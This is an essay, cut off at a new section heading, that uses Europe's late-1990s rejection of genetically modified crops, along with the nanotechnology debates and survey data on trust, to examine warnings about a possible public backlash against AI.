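# The Controversy over Genetically Modified Crops as a Warning for AI

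## The European rejection of GM crops and its use as a warning about AI

Genetically modified (GM) crops are crops whose DNA scientists have altered by genetic engineering. In the late 1990s, shoppers, supermarkets and governments in much of Europe turned against these crops and the food made from them within about three years, while American farmers kept planting GM seed on millions of hectares. Scientists and policymakers have since used the episode as a cautionary tale. In the 2000s they warned against letting nanotechnology become "another GM", and from 2017 they gave the same warning about artificial intelligence. They meant different things by it, largely because they disagreed about what had gone wrong with GM.

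### The first GM crops

Genetic engineering began in American laboratories in the early 1970s. One of its first commercial successes was insulin made by engineered bacteria, which US regulators approved in 1982. Engineered microbes now make most of the world's insulin, and diabetics accepted the drug with far less controversy than genetically modified food later caused.

Genetically modified food went on sale twelve years later. *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us* (Mohorčich, 2018), a history written for people developing other new foods, begins with the Flavr Savr, a tomato that the Californian firm Calgene started selling in May 1994. An added gene slowed the breakdown of pectin, so the fruit kept longer. Calgene labelled the tomato as genetically engineered, handed out brochures explaining how, and printed a telephone number for questions. People bought it, but the product failed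 because Calgene knew very little about shipping tomatoes, and staff had to remove some loads with shovels. Monsanto, an American chemical and seed company, bought the firm in 1997.

The GM crops that spread were soya, maize, cotton and oilseed rape, and most carried one or both of two traits, herbicide tolerance and insect resistance. Herbicide tolerance lets a farmer spray a whole field with weedkiller without killing the crop. Monsanto sold both the weedkiller Roundup and the seed that survived it. Insect-resistant crops carry a gene from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt) and use it to produce a protein that kills certain pests. Monsanto and the companies that merged into Syngenta and Aventis held roughly half the market in GM seed at the end of the 1990s.

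Both traits save farmers money or trouble, and farmers adopted GM crops quickly. According to industry figures that Mohorčich reproduces, the world area under GM crops grew from 1.7 million hectares in 1996 to 39.9 million in 1999. Shoppers, however, could see no difference in a product such as soya oil, and any reduction in price was too small to notice.

### From the first shipments to the moratorium

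Until 1996, few Europeans outside laboratories, ministries and campaign groups were interested in GM crops. Activists, including the German Greens, had questioned the safety of genetic engineering since the 1980s. They had met with counterparts in other countries and developed a shared critique. The European Community had passed its first rules on releasing GM organisms in 1990.

In March 1996, after years of official assurances that beef was safe, the British government announced that mad cow disease had probably spread to people and was killing them. Later that year the first shipments of American GM soya reached European ports. Exporters had mixed the GM beans with ordinary ones, so shoppers had no way to avoid them. In February 1997 Scottish scientists presented Dolly, a sheep they had cloned from an adult cell. Neither mad cow disease nor Dolly involved GM crops, but both are usually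 counted as trigger events, which are widely reported events that turn attention and opinion against a technology, whether or not the technology caused them. Mohorčich opens by quoting a North London woman on GM organisms in 1996: "The minute they tell you not to worry about something, you worry." Opposition then rose quickly, and in France it went from 46% to 65% by 1999.

National governments acted next. EU approval was supposed to allow a product to be sold in every member state, but a safeguard clause let a government suspend sales in its own country if it saw a risk. Austria used the clause in early 1997 against a Bt maize that the EU had just approved, and other member states followed.

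In March 1998 Iceland Foods, a British supermarket chain, said it would remove GM ingredients from its own-brand products. By the spring of 1999 almost every large supermarket chain and food manufacturer in western Europe had made a similar promise. Mohorčich, drawing on the sociologist Rachel Schurman and the political scientist William Munro, attributes this speed to the structure of the supply chain, in which each firm depends on the firms it sells to. If a supermarket refuses an ingredient because it fears losing customers, its manufacturers have to refuse it too, and the pressure passes up to grain traders and seed companies. Campaigners therefore only had to make a few retailers nervous, without persuading farmers or even most shoppers.

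The Pusztai affair came between Iceland's announcement and the last of the supermarket promises. In August 1998 Árpád Pusztai, a protein scientist at the Rowett Institute in Aberdeen, said on British television that GM potatoes had stunted the growth of rats and weakened their immune systems. He had not finished or published the work. The institute suspended him and seized his data, and the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, criticised the design of the experiment. *The Lancet* printed part of the results in 1999, which set off a second round of controversy. The study was poor evidence about potatoes, but it gave the press a story about a scientist who raised an alarm and then lost his job.

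The last stage was the de facto moratorium, when the EU approved almost no new GM products, though no law forbade approvals. Some writers date its start to October 1998, when the EU gave its last approval under the old rules. Others date it to June 1999, when five governments (Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg) declared at a meeting of environment ministers that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing. Some accounts end it in 2002, when a stricter directive took effect, but most choose 2004, when the European Commission approved a GM sweetcorn. Mohorčich uses both starting dates and adds that the moratorium never really ended.

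### "Frankenfood"

"Frankenfood", the best-known hostile name for GM food, is older than the European controversy. According to Word Histories' *‘Franken-’* (2022), Paul Lewis, an English professor at Boston College, coined it in a letter that the *New York Times* printed on 16 June 1992. When linguists discussed the word on a mailing list in 1999, Barrett's *new term* reproduced the letter in full, and Shapiro's *Frankenfood* reported that a search of the Nexis news database left no doubt about the coinage. Critics had occasionally applied the name Frankenstein to food before 1992, but with a different target. Word Histories' *‘Frankenstein food’* (2022) cites a letter-writer in Yonkers, New York, who attacked "Frankenstein food technologists" in 1969 over industrial processing.

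In Mary Shelley's 1818 novel *Frankenstein*, a scientist builds a living creature and loses control of it. Calling a tomato Frankenfood suggests, without evidence, that it is unnatural, that its makers are reckless and that it may harm whoever eats it. The word spread quickly. Merriam-Webster's *'Frankenstein' and 'Frankenfood'* quotes a September 1992 passage from *The Times* of London, which said American pressure groups used the word to evoke a mad scientist over a pot of poisons. A 1999 citation collected by Word Spy, a website on new words, describes the French using it amid protests all over Europe.

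The word "Frankenfood" probably does not deserve a large share of the blame for Europe's rejection of GM crops. Lewis coined it in the United States four years before GM soya arrived in Europe, and Americans kept eating GM food. He also had a specific complaint, which was that the US Food and Drug Administration had decided to exempt genetically engineered crops from case-by-case review. His joke about villagers with torches was about scientists selling food that no regulator had examined individually.

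People have used Frankenstein language about AI too, but no single word has become an everyday name for the technology. Isaac Asimov wrote of a "Frankenstein complex", the fear that robots will turn on their makers, and a 2018 *Guardian* essay used the term "Franken-algorithms". In *UK Compass*, a British opinion study, people asked to describe AI in their own words used "monsters", alongside "brains", "machines" and "fakes". "Monsters" is a similar image, but it is weak evidence that AI has a label equivalent to "Frankenfood".

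### The warnings of 2017 and 2018

The comparison with AI reached the British Parliament in 2017, when a House of Lords committee on artificial intelligence asked for views on topics including how the public saw the technology. By October the committee had accepted 207 written submissions, according to UK Parliament's *Lords Artificial Intelligence Committee publishes written evidence*. Imperial College London and University College London both warned that AI could face the hostility that GM crops had met, and the *Guardian* reported the warning.

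The committee's final report, *AI in the UK* (2018), named University College London, the Royal Academy of Engineering and the Conservative peer Baroness Harding among those who feared a repeat of the GM controversy. Many AI researchers told the committee that Hollywood and sensational journalism had given the public an unduly dark view of AI, and they wanted someone to tell a more positive story. This is close to what critics call the deficit model, the assumption that people oppose a technology because they do not understand it. The committee gave a different explanation for the rejection of GM crops. It wrote that companies and researchers had struggled to explain how individual consumers would benefit, and people concluded that large corporations would gain the most. AI might provoke the same reaction, it argued, because many of its benefits would arise "behind the scenes", and it was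 up to businesses to pass them on through better and cheaper services. The committee's explanation of the GM case is plausible, but so are several others, and it offered no research to support its own.

Perrin and Mikhailov, two other contributors to the debate, feared that a backlash would restrict AI in the public sector and leave companies unchecked. GM crops are a poor precedent for this, since companies in Europe were the first to retreat from them. But campaigners can inspect a supermarket's shelves, and its customers can shop elsewhere. A bank that uses AI to score loan applications is much harder to boycott, so the fear may still be sound.

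The most widely circulated warning came from Jim Al-Khalili, a physicist at the University of Surrey and incoming president of the British Science Association. At a press event on 5 September 2018, he said there was "a real danger of a public backlash against AI", potentially like the one against GM (Laursen, 2018, *Why a Top Scientist Thinks AI Could Face a Massive Public Backlash*). The association had held a session on the lessons of GM the previous winter, at a meeting described in SCI's *Huxley Summit* (2017), where speakers discussed the mistakes of scientists, industry and government.

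Al-Khalili said that if the public becomes disengaged, political leaders will treat AI as less of a priority, according to City AM's *Top scientist warns that artificial intelligence could suffer a ‘backlash’*. He reasoned that regulation may then come too late, the public sector will fail to use the technology to its full potential, and inequality may grow. Development could also end up "uncontrolled and unregulated" in the hands of a few powerful companies, according to Computing's *UK must avoid 'fear-driven backlash' in artificial intelligence*. The Irish Times' *AI may face public backlash warns British Science Association* reports that he thought change was coming too fast and that government regulation was needed to assure people that researchers and companies would act responsibly.

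Part of Al-Khalili's warning fits the GM case poorly, because the European public of 1999 was highly engaged and its leaders treated the subject as urgent. He seems to have conflated two dangers, an angry public and an indifferent one, and GM crops are a precedent only for the angry one.

The comparison was still in use in April 2025, when the crossbench peer Baroness Freeman of Steventon said in a Lords debate on engineering biology that the field remained under the shadow of the GM debates of about 25 years earlier. She treated those debates as a model to avoid and took their lesson to be about trust (*Engineering Biology (Science and Technology Committee Report) Debate*, Parallel Parliament, 2025).

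### The argument and its five lessons

Stripped of the particulars, the warnings share one form:

- GM crops had some feature F.
- F caused Europeans to reject them.
- AI has F as well.
- So AI risks rejection.

It is hard to tell which features of GM crops caused Europe to reject them, because the crops had many features at once and there is only one European rejection to study. In the United States, the same companies sold the same seeds and shoppers gained just as little, but nothing like the European rejection followed. Corporate ownership and the lack of consumer benefits therefore cannot have been enough on their own, though they may have mattered in combination with something more European, such as the collapse of trust in food officials after mad cow disease. Patients also accepted insulin that was made by engineered bacteria and sold at a profit, which suggests that genetic engineering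 as such did not cause the rejection, and that people forgive a good deal in a product that plainly helps them.

The claim that AI has F also needs checking, and rechecking as AI changes. In 2018 the Lords committee thought that many of AI's gains in efficiency and productivity would probably not be visible. Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, a great many people have used AI directly and by choice.

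Some campaigners for a pause in AI development see Europe's rejection of GM crops as encouraging rather than a warning, because a fairly small movement beat a rich industry without a catastrophe to point to.

Those who do want to avoid a repeat fill in F differently, and each choice brings its own advice. There are five main lessons.

- Earn trust. Here F is distrust of the companies and officials who vouch for the technology. Several witnesses to the Lords committee wanted public engagement to build trust in AI. Others objected that some uses of AI would not deserve it, and the historian David Edgerton warned Parliament against trying to make people embrace changes "dictated from above". The lesson is defensible if it means being trustworthy, and much less so if it means sounding trustworthy.
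- Limit corporate control. F is the ownership of an important technology by a handful of firms, a few seed companies then and a few AI developers now.
- Spread the benefits. F is a product whose gains go to producers while consumers are asked to put up with whatever risk there is. This was the committee's reading, and it differs from the complaint about corporate control: a monopolist can make something people love, and a hundred small firms can make something useless to them.
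- Involve the public early. F is a technology that people first hear of when it is already on the shelf. The usual remedy is upstream engagement, or public discussion of a technology's purposes and ownership while its direction can still be changed. An information campaign after launch does not count.
- Do not overregulate. On this view the lasting damage came from the law. Some defenders of GM crops argue that regulators singled out genetic engineering as uniquely risky, and so confirmed the fear they meant to calm while making new crops too expensive to develop.

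The advice against overregulation can conflict with the other advice. Limiting corporate control usually takes legislation. Al-Khalili wanted regulation because it would reassure people, and Lewis's original Frankenfood letter protested against a regulator doing less. But heavy rules can also increase corporate control by entrenching the biggest companies, which can best afford to comply.

Europe had rules on GM organisms from 1990, but for six years hardly anyone outside the field noticed them. Much stricter rules came after supermarkets had taken GM foods off their shelves. If the strict rules were mostly a result of Europe's rejection of GM crops, regulating AI companies lightly would do little to prevent a backlash against AI and might help cause one.

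## Interviews, case histories and the nanotechnology precedent

Between February and April 2004, about five years after British supermarkets turned against GM food, researchers from Lancaster University and Demos, a London think tank, interviewed ten people who had dealt with GM crops professionally. They spoke to two former heads of the council that funds British biology research, a former chief scientist at the environment department, an adviser at the European Commission, an MP, a senior scientist from the agrochemical company Zeneca, campaigners from Greenpeace and GeneWatch, and two former members of the committee that vetted GM crops for the government. Kearnes, Grove-White and colleagues concluded from the interviews in *From Bio to Nano* (2006) that this vetting had helped to cause the controversy.

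### Why the argument was about safety

The method of vetting GM crops came from older technologies. Public opposition to nuclear power in the 1970s had led British officials to develop formal procedures for calculating the probability of an accident, building on work in the chemical industry. European governments adapted these procedures for GM crops in Directive 90/220/EEC, a 1990 law that required a risk assessment before anyone released a GM organism. Britain gave the job to the Advisory Committee on Releases to the Environment (ACRE). Officials considered the system precautionary because it made companies look for hazards before anyone had evidence of harm.

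ACRE examined one crop at a time and considered only direct harm to health or the environment. But work in 1996 and 1997 by some of the same Lancaster researchers had found that people also worried that companies and governments had already made the decisions, that shoppers would be unable to avoid GM food, and that corporations would control the food supply. Since ACRE was the only official body assessing GM releases, those worries had no official place, and people who objected on any ground ended up arguing about safety. Ministers replied that the crops were safe, which did not address ownership or choice, and they lost credibility each time they repeated it.

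Even Greenpeace argued this way. Its chief scientist, Doug Parr, told the interviewers that values lay behind some of its campaigning, but that its official position was about scientific risks. He said that ideas of what is natural differ between Britain and China, and that a global organisation needed a standard it could apply everywhere.

John Beringer, who had chaired ACRE, described a problem that the committee noticed early but had not solved by the time he left. Suppose a company applies to sell an oilseed rape that resists insects. The variety will cover a small share of British farmland, so it will kill few insects overall and deprive few birds of food, and the committee has no reason to refuse it. Each later application looks just as harmless. In an invented example, a crop that halves the insects in its own fields and covers 2% of farmland removes about 1% of the country's farmland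 insects. Thirty such crops remove about 30%, even though the committee found no reason to refuse any of them. "Where is the mechanism to put it all together?" Beringer asked. He had a similar worry about new genes combining in the field. The first applicant has to consider only one new gene, but the fourth has to consider three earlier ones as well. Four genes can form 11 combinations of two or more, and ten genes can form 1,013.

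Julie Hill, an environmentalist on the committee, added that ACRE had attached very strict conditions to field trials. These kept the trials safe but also meant that nobody learned what would happen when farmers grew the crop commercially.

Beringer's and Hill's complaints are about risk, so more science and a better risk assessment could address them. The EU attempted such an assessment in 2001, with a directive that covered wider ecological effects. No risk assessment could have settled whether Monsanto should own the seed, because that is a political decision. Kearnes and colleagues treat all of these as failures of one narrow system, even though they need different remedies.

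### Who misled whom

Some of the interviewees blamed campaigners and journalists instead. Raymond Baker, a former head of the research council, complained of dishonesty and distortion, and Nigel Poole of Zeneca said that people had been told "downright lies". This is a version of the deficit model in which people misunderstand the technology because somebody deceived them. British scientific institutions had relied on the model since 1985, when the Royal Society told scientists in a report that promoting public understanding was part of their job. A House of Lords committee officially dropped the model in 2000. Kearnes and colleagues think it survived in a subtler form, in which officials consult the public but still assume that the public is worried about the same risk the experts are measuring.

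They reply to Baker and Poole that campaign groups mostly followed public unease. Greenpeace protested against the first shipment of GM soya in 1996 and then spent a long time debating whether to do anything more. Friends of the Earth took up the subject only in 1998, when the RSPB, a bird charity, was warning of the danger to wildlife. People who thought the big organisations were doing too little set up their own networks, such as Genetix Snowball.

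This is a good answer to the claim that campaigners invented the unease. It does not show that they told the truth or that they had little influence later, and how quickly supermarkets gave in suggests that they had a lot. Both accounts could be right. If officials will only discuss safety, an opponent's most useful argument is a frightening claim about safety, whether or not it is true.

The ten interviews are decent evidence of how ACRE worked and what its members noticed at the time, but poor evidence of why shoppers rejected GM food, because the researchers interviewed no retailers, farmers or ordinary shoppers. Everyone they did interview knew how the controversy had turned out and had their own part in it to defend. The researchers also relied on their own experience of the events.

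The United States is a bigger problem for their explanation. According to Kuzma, Najmaie and Larson's *Evaluating Oversight Systems for Emerging Technologies* (2009), American policy from 1986 was to judge GM products under existing laws, and companies consulted the food regulator about GM food voluntarily. Official reviews therefore gave no more consideration to ownership and choice than they did in Britain, yet most Americans stayed neutral or unaware. Denmark is a problem for the opposite reason. Kearnes and colleagues list it among the countries that organised wider public debate about GM crops, but its government also joined the June 1999 declaration against new approvals. So narrow vetting does not always lead to rejection, which can also happen despite broader discussion. The mechanism probably also requires a public that already distrusts official assurances, and mad cow disease had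 just created that distrust in Britain.

### Nanotechnology as the next GM

Nanotechnology is the engineering of materials and devices between roughly 1 and 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) in size. Familiar substances can behave differently at that scale. Gold, for example, is normally inert but becomes an effective catalyst. The American writer Eric Drexler had imagined tiny machines that copy themselves until they smother the world in "grey goo". He later disowned the scenario, but by 2003 it had reached novelists and Prince Charles, and the ETC Group, a small Canadian campaign organisation, wanted a moratorium on commercial production of new nanomaterials.

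*See-through Science*, a Demos pamphlet by Wilsdon and Willis (2004), described policymakers as desperate to avoid "the next GM". Wilsdon and Willis argued that nanotechnology was roughly where biotechnology had been around 1980, before companies and governments had committed themselves to particular products. Once they commit, the public can debate little except safety rules. Wilsdon and Willis therefore wanted public engagement to move upstream, to the questions of who owns the technology, who benefits from it and what it is for. They told the press that scientists could face "another public backlash" if a meaningful debate did not start soon (Pincock, *Avoiding a nanotech backlash*).

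*Nanoscience and nanotechnologies*, which the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering published in July 2004, also called for public debate to begin before positions hardened. Most of its recommendations were more conventional, such as research on the health and environmental effects of nanoparticles and regulation to limit people's exposure to them. The government adopted the language of upstream debate in its ten-year science strategy. One reason it gave was that public scepticism might otherwise hold back technologies that were ready to use.

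Critics raised two objections to the comparison in 2006. The first was that it exaggerated the chance of a backlash. GM food is one kind of product, and people care a lot about whether their food is natural. "Nanotechnology" covers hundreds of unrelated things, many in fields such as electronics that people already think of as artificial. In *Governing at the Nanoscale*, Kearnes, Macnaghten and Wilsdon (2006) conceded that the analogy "quickly breaks down" under scrutiny, but they still thought GM crops showed how badly governments handle new technologies at an early stage.

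The usual story that GM went from "wow" to "yuck" was also wrong. American nanotechnologists liked to tell it and say that their own field might follow, but *nanophobia phobia* (2006), a blog post, relays the reply of Arie Rip, a Dutch scholar of technology, that genetic engineering had critics from the beginning. Rip also thought much of the worry about public fear came from nanotechnology's own insiders.

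The second objection was that the comparison made public engagement look like a way of preventing a backlash. An organisation that engages people for this reason will count acceptance as success and continued opposition as failure, and it can stop listening once everyone seems calm. If people have a right to a say in how a technology develops, they have it whether or not they are about to revolt. Wilsdon and Willis had seen this danger. They distinguished three reasons for engagement: it serves the organiser's interests, it is the right thing to do, or it improves the decision. They wanted engagement for the third reason, but "avoid the next GM", the argument that got ministers' attention, appealed to the first. Macnaghten, Kearnes and Wynne, in *Nanotechnology, governance and public deliberation*, saw the same thing happening in the United States, where funders treated social research partly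 as a way to help products succeed commercially.

### What upstream engagement achieved

In practice it mostly meant conversation. The Lancaster and Demos researchers ran five focus groups in London and Manchester that each met twice. On 5 November 2005 they brought 12 of the participants together with 12 nanoscientists for a day at the Natural History Museum. Kearnes, Macnaghten and Wilsdon report that the members of the public left feeling empowered and the scientists welcomed the chance to reflect. No grant or regulation depended on what anyone said. Demos then ran further experiments for two years with partners including the Environment Agency and Unilever, which it described in *Nanodialogues*.

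One exercise did affect a decision. In 2008 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which funds British research, held public workshops before choosing which areas of medical nanotechnology to support with £15 million. Corbyn (2008), in *Nanotech research funding halted by a thumbs-down from the public*, reported that EPSRC had declined to fund some research largely because the public objected, in what was thought to be the first case of its kind. EPSRC wrote to Times Higher Education, which had printed the article, to say that the workshops were one of several sources of advice for a single funding call, and that it still accepted proposals in every area of nanotechnology. The physicist Richard Jones complained on his blog, in a comment under *What the public think about nanomedicine*, that the headline was the opposite of the truth, because the participants had strongly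 supported the research. The workshops had a modest influence, helping to decide how to spend one sum of money, but that was more than the day at the museum could do.

Miller (2008), in *Nanotechnology and the public interest*, argued that governments and industry had not acted on the lessons they claimed to have learned from GM food, which were that the public needed socially useful products, an early two-way dialogue and confidence in the regulation of risk. *A beacon or just a landmark?* (Responsible Nano Forum, 2009), a collection of comments on the Royal Society report five years after it appeared, contains support for Miller's complaint. Andrew Maynard, an adviser on nanotechnology in Washington, pointed out that people were releasing loose nanoparticles at 45 sites around the world to clean up soil and water, although the Royal Society report had recommended that governments prohibit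 this until they knew more. An anonymous contributor from a pharmaceutical company said that firms had become afraid of the public finding out what was in their products, and were repeating the GM debacle.

But nanotechnology has not met with anything like the rejection of GM food. Maynard wrote in 2009 that nanotechnologies had had "a fairly easy ride", that public awareness remained low and that nobody had died. In 2021 hundreds of millions of people accepted Covid vaccines that used fatty nanoparticles to carry their active ingredient, and those who refused rarely gave nanotechnology as the main reason.

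Anthony Seaton, who helped write the Royal Society report, gave it much of the credit. He remembered opposing sides forming in 2004 and thought the report had calmed the public and the researchers. He was judging his own work, but he may be partly right, since a report that took toxic particles seriously could have satisfied some people who would otherwise have campaigned.

The case that the public dialogues prevented a backlash is weaker. Very few people took part in them, and most of the population had barely heard of nanotechnology. Nick Pidgeon, another member of the working group, said in 2009 that the United States was only beginning to catch up with British public engagement, yet Americans had not rebelled either. France organised a national debate on nanotechnology in 2009 and 2010, and protesters disrupted so many meetings that the organisers cancelled some.

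Most new technologies never provoke a mass rejection, so the absence of one is weak evidence that engagement prevented a backlash. Suppose nanotechnology had a 10% chance of a backlash without engagement, and no chance if engagement worked. A decade without a backlash was then certain if engagement worked and 90% likely if it did nothing. Someone who initially thought these two possibilities equally likely should end up about 53% confident that engagement worked.

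### GM Nation?, a debate held too late

The British government held a national debate on GM crops in the summer of 2003, four years after most supermarkets had settled their policies on them. The government's advisers on agricultural biotechnology had recommended the debate, which was called GM Nation?. It included more than 600 public meetings, which anyone could attend. People returned about 37,000 questionnaires, most of them hostile to GM crops. The organisers expected volunteers to have stronger views than everyone else, so they also recruited 77 people with no history of involvement. These people met twice in small groups, with two weeks in between to learn more. They started out less hostile, but many of their worries deepened as they learned. This is a small piece of evidence against the deficit model, which predicts that learning more would have eased their worries.

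An independent evaluation found that the debate had too little money, failed to reach enough people who were new to the subject and left little room for real deliberation. Wilsdon and Willis thought the timing was a worse problem, because companies had already developed the crops. The government also never explained what it would do with the results. In March 2004 ministers said that they saw no scientific case for a blanket ban, that they would continue to assess crops case by case, and that farmers could grow one GM maize under certain conditions. Bayer, which owned the maize, withdrew it within weeks because the conditions made it uneconomic. People had spent a summer asking who needed GM crops, but the government kept its case-by-case approach, which did not address that question.

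Britain had also tried debating GM crops early, and that was not enough. In 1994, two years before the first GM soya arrived, the Science Museum and the biology research council organised a three-day conference on plant biotechnology in London, at which a panel of ordinary citizens questioned experts in front of more than 300 people. Wilsdon and Willis quote a commentator who called it an admirable initiative in "a political cul-de-sac", because nobody had to act on the panel's conclusions.

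The best precedent for public engagement that carries authority is an older American case. In June 1976 the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called a public hearing on experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) with recombinant DNA, the technique behind GM crops. According to *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology on precedents for governing AI, a local review board met in public twice a week that autumn and questioned the scientists about their plans. The scientists had good reason to answer, because the city was threatening to ban the research if the board could not agree on acceptable rules. In February 1977 the city council passed an ordinance that was stricter than the federal guidelines and provided for inspections and a biohazards committee. Cambridge then became one of the world's centres of biotechnology.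 Harvard and MIT probably deserve most of the credit, but the rules evidently did not drive the industry away.

### What is still upstream in AI

AI as a whole is no longer at an early stage, and a national debate on whether people want it would have the same problem as GM Nation? did. But AI companies keep making new decisions about how their models should behave, where to sell them and what to train next, and the public could still influence some of these. In August 2025 OpenAI published the results of a survey that asked about a thousand people in several countries how its models should behave. OpenAI compared their answers with its written rules and changed some of the rules where people disagreed with them. The respondents did not deliberate together, and OpenAI chose both the questions and which objections to accept. Still, unlike the 1994 conference, the survey had an identifiable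 effect on a product.

In the EPSRC workshops, too, a body with a decision to make asked the public about part of it and then took some of the advice. Neither exercise let people ask whether the work should go ahead at all. The citizens of Cambridge could ask that because their council had the power to refuse. Councils that have to approve new data centres have some of the same power today, but they can bargain mostly over land, electricity and water, and have little say in what the models inside will do.

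## Surveys and experiments on GM food and AI

The best record of European public opinion on GM food comes from the Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey. Interviewers questioned about 1,000 people per country in most member states in 1996 and again in 1999, before and after the supermarkets gave in. They asked whether GM food was useful, risky and morally acceptable, and whether people would encourage it.

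### How far European opinion moved

Gaskell (2000), in *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union*, found that only three of the 16 possible combinations of answers to four yes-or-no questions were common. Supporters thought GM food was useful, acceptable and safe. Risk-tolerant supporters thought it was useful and acceptable but risky. Opponents thought it was useless, unacceptable and risky. Gaskell called these three groups together the "decided public" and calculated the percentages only from their answers.

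On this measure, opposition rose between 1996 and 1999 from 46% to 65% in France, from 51% to 81% in Greece and from 33% to 53% in Britain. Mohorčich gives the 1999 British figure as 51% in the text but 53% in the table. The table is right, because *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2005* (Gaskell, Allansdottir and colleagues, 2006) puts British support in 1999 at 47%.

The decided public was only about half of the people interviewed. Across the EU, opponents rose from 39% to 53% of the decided public, but only from 20% to 24% of all respondents. Supporters of both kinds together fell by more, from 32% to 21% of all respondents, and the share with mixed or incomplete answers grew from 48% to 55%.

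A simpler measure leaves out only the people who answered "don't know". The European Commission's *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2010* gives the share of the remaining respondents who agreed with encouraging GM food, and the second column below shows the share who did not.

| 1996 to 1999 | Opponents among the decided public | Would not encourage GM food, among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|
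| France | 46% to 65% | 57% to 72% |
| Greece | 51% to 81% | 51% to 79% |
| Britain | 33% to 53% | 48% to 63% |

The rise was therefore real, though in France and Britain it was smaller on the simpler measure. It also lasted, and by 2010 only 16% of French people with an opinion wanted to encourage GM food.

Europeans now seem to worry less about GM food than about several other things in their diet. In spring 2025, interviewers for the European Commission's *Food safety in the EU* (2025) asked people to choose up to five food topics that concerned them most. GM ingredients ranked ninth of 15, with 25% choosing them, compared with 39% for pesticide residues and 9% for genome editing and other new biotechnology. But people could choose only topics they had heard of, and 59% had heard of GM ingredients. About four in ten of that group must have chosen them.

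Low concern about GM food does not mean that people accept it. In Pew Research Center's *Many publics around world doubt safety of genetically modified foods* (2020), 62% of Italians called GM food unsafe. In Spain, where farmers grow GM maize, 47% called it unsafe and 13% called it safe. European shops sell so little GM food that most people there have little reason to think about it.

### American opinion of AI

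Americans turned against AI about as quickly as Europeans had turned against GM food. Pew Research Center has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, as ChatGPT became widely known. It has hardly changed since and was 52% again in June 2026, when only 9% were more excited than concerned, half the share in 2021.

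Other surveys suggest that opinion has worsened recently. Nearly four in ten Americans told Bentley University and Gallup in 2026 that AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier, Semafor reported. In YouGov polls, negative views of AI rose from 34% to just over 50% in three years, according to Axios' *An AI hate wave is here*. An Economist/YouGov poll in spring 2026 found that over 70% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, including 68% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

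These questions differ from the Eurobarometer's, so the percentages are only roughly comparable, but the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good is larger than the 24% of Europeans who firmly opposed GM food in 1999. If AI has so far avoided in the United States the kind of rejection GM food met in Europe, popularity is probably not the reason.

People in many other countries are more positive about AI. The share of respondents worldwide who expect AI to do more good than harm rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, according to Stanford figures reported by Axios. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, an Ipsos survey of 32 countries, found more excitement in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America. Americans, who ate GM food while Europeans rejected it, are now among the most pessimistic about AI, so their acceptance of GM food evidently did not come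 from a general tolerance of new technology.

### Does trust decide?

Ngaire Woods, the dean of Oxford University's school of government, argued in a July 2026 article in The Manila Times that most people cannot evaluate a clinical trial or a safety claim about machine learning. They therefore judge GM food, vaccines and AI by whether each seems safe, useful and responsibly managed, and by whether they trust the institutions behind it. Woods attributed falling confidence in vaccines mainly to falling trust in those institutions, and secondarily to new evidence. The share of Americans who called vaccination extremely important fell from 64% in 2001 to 40% in 2024. Woods advised technology companies to help governments build effective regulation, because the companies will need the trust it creates.

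Woods wrote that the share of Americans who believed GM food was safe fell to 37% by 2014 and 27% by 2020. Both figures are accurate and come from Pew Research Center, but Pew offered different answer choices in the two surveys. In 2014, 37% called GM food safe and 57% called it unsafe, so only about 6% gave no view. In the later survey, from 2019 and 2020, people could also say that they did not know enough. According to Conrow, a journalist who covered the results, 33% of Americans chose that answer, 27% said safe and 38% said unsafe.

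The share calling GM food unsafe thus fell by 19 points, almost twice as much as the share calling it safe. Among people who took a side, 39% called it safe in 2014 and 42% did in the later survey. The people who chose the new answer may not have been typical, so these figures do not prove that opinion stayed the same. But the new answer could explain the entire fall that Woods describes.

Pew repeated a question about GM food, which makes its results a better guide to how American opinion changed. In 2016, 39% of Americans said GM food was worse for health than other food, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Pew survey* (2016). By October 2019 the figure was 51%, and Genetic Literacy Project's *51% of Americans say GMO-derived food is unhealthy* (2020) reports that the rise had happened by 2018. American opinion of GM food worsened, but more than a decade after Europe rejected it.

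Some evidence supports Woods's wider argument, which does not depend on the mistaken comparison. Pew Research Center found that Americans who thought scientists clearly understood the health effects of GM food were more likely to call it safe. In 2014, only 28% of Americans thought scientists clearly understood these effects. Knowledge also seems to matter. Among Dutch people with some education after secondary school, half of those who had taken at least three science courses called GM food safe, compared with 27% of those who had taken fewer. Science courses may also increase trust in scientists, so these surveys cannot cleanly separate the effects of knowledge and trust.

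European opinion after 1999 is harder for Woods to explain. Gaskell, Allansdottir and colleagues found that trust in industry, and in the scientists who worked for industry and universities, had improved substantially by 2005. Optimism about biotechnology in general had returned to its 1991 level. But among people who had made up their minds, support for GM food was 48% in Britain, almost the same as in 1999, and had fallen from 35% to 29% in France and from 49% to 30% in Germany. Support did not recover when some trust returned, though the earlier loss of trust may have helped to turn people against GM food.

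Trust in government cannot be enough to make people accept every new technology. Woods names South Korea and India among the places where people trust their government and are excited about AI, yet 57% of South Koreans and 58% of Indians told Pew that GM food was unsafe, compared with 38% of Americans.

Support for restricting AI also varies with whom people trust. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a nationally representative American survey from 2023. People who trusted AI companies were less inclined to support restrictions such as slowing AI down or banning some systems, but people who trusted the government were more inclined to support them. Woods warns that distrust leads to demands for stricter regulation. That fits distrust of companies, but people who distrust the government may not want it to regulate anything. These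 are correlations from a single survey, but they suggest that a more trusted government might face more demands to restrict AI, so AI companies should not expect better government to make the public more permissive.

### What people do when the choice costs something

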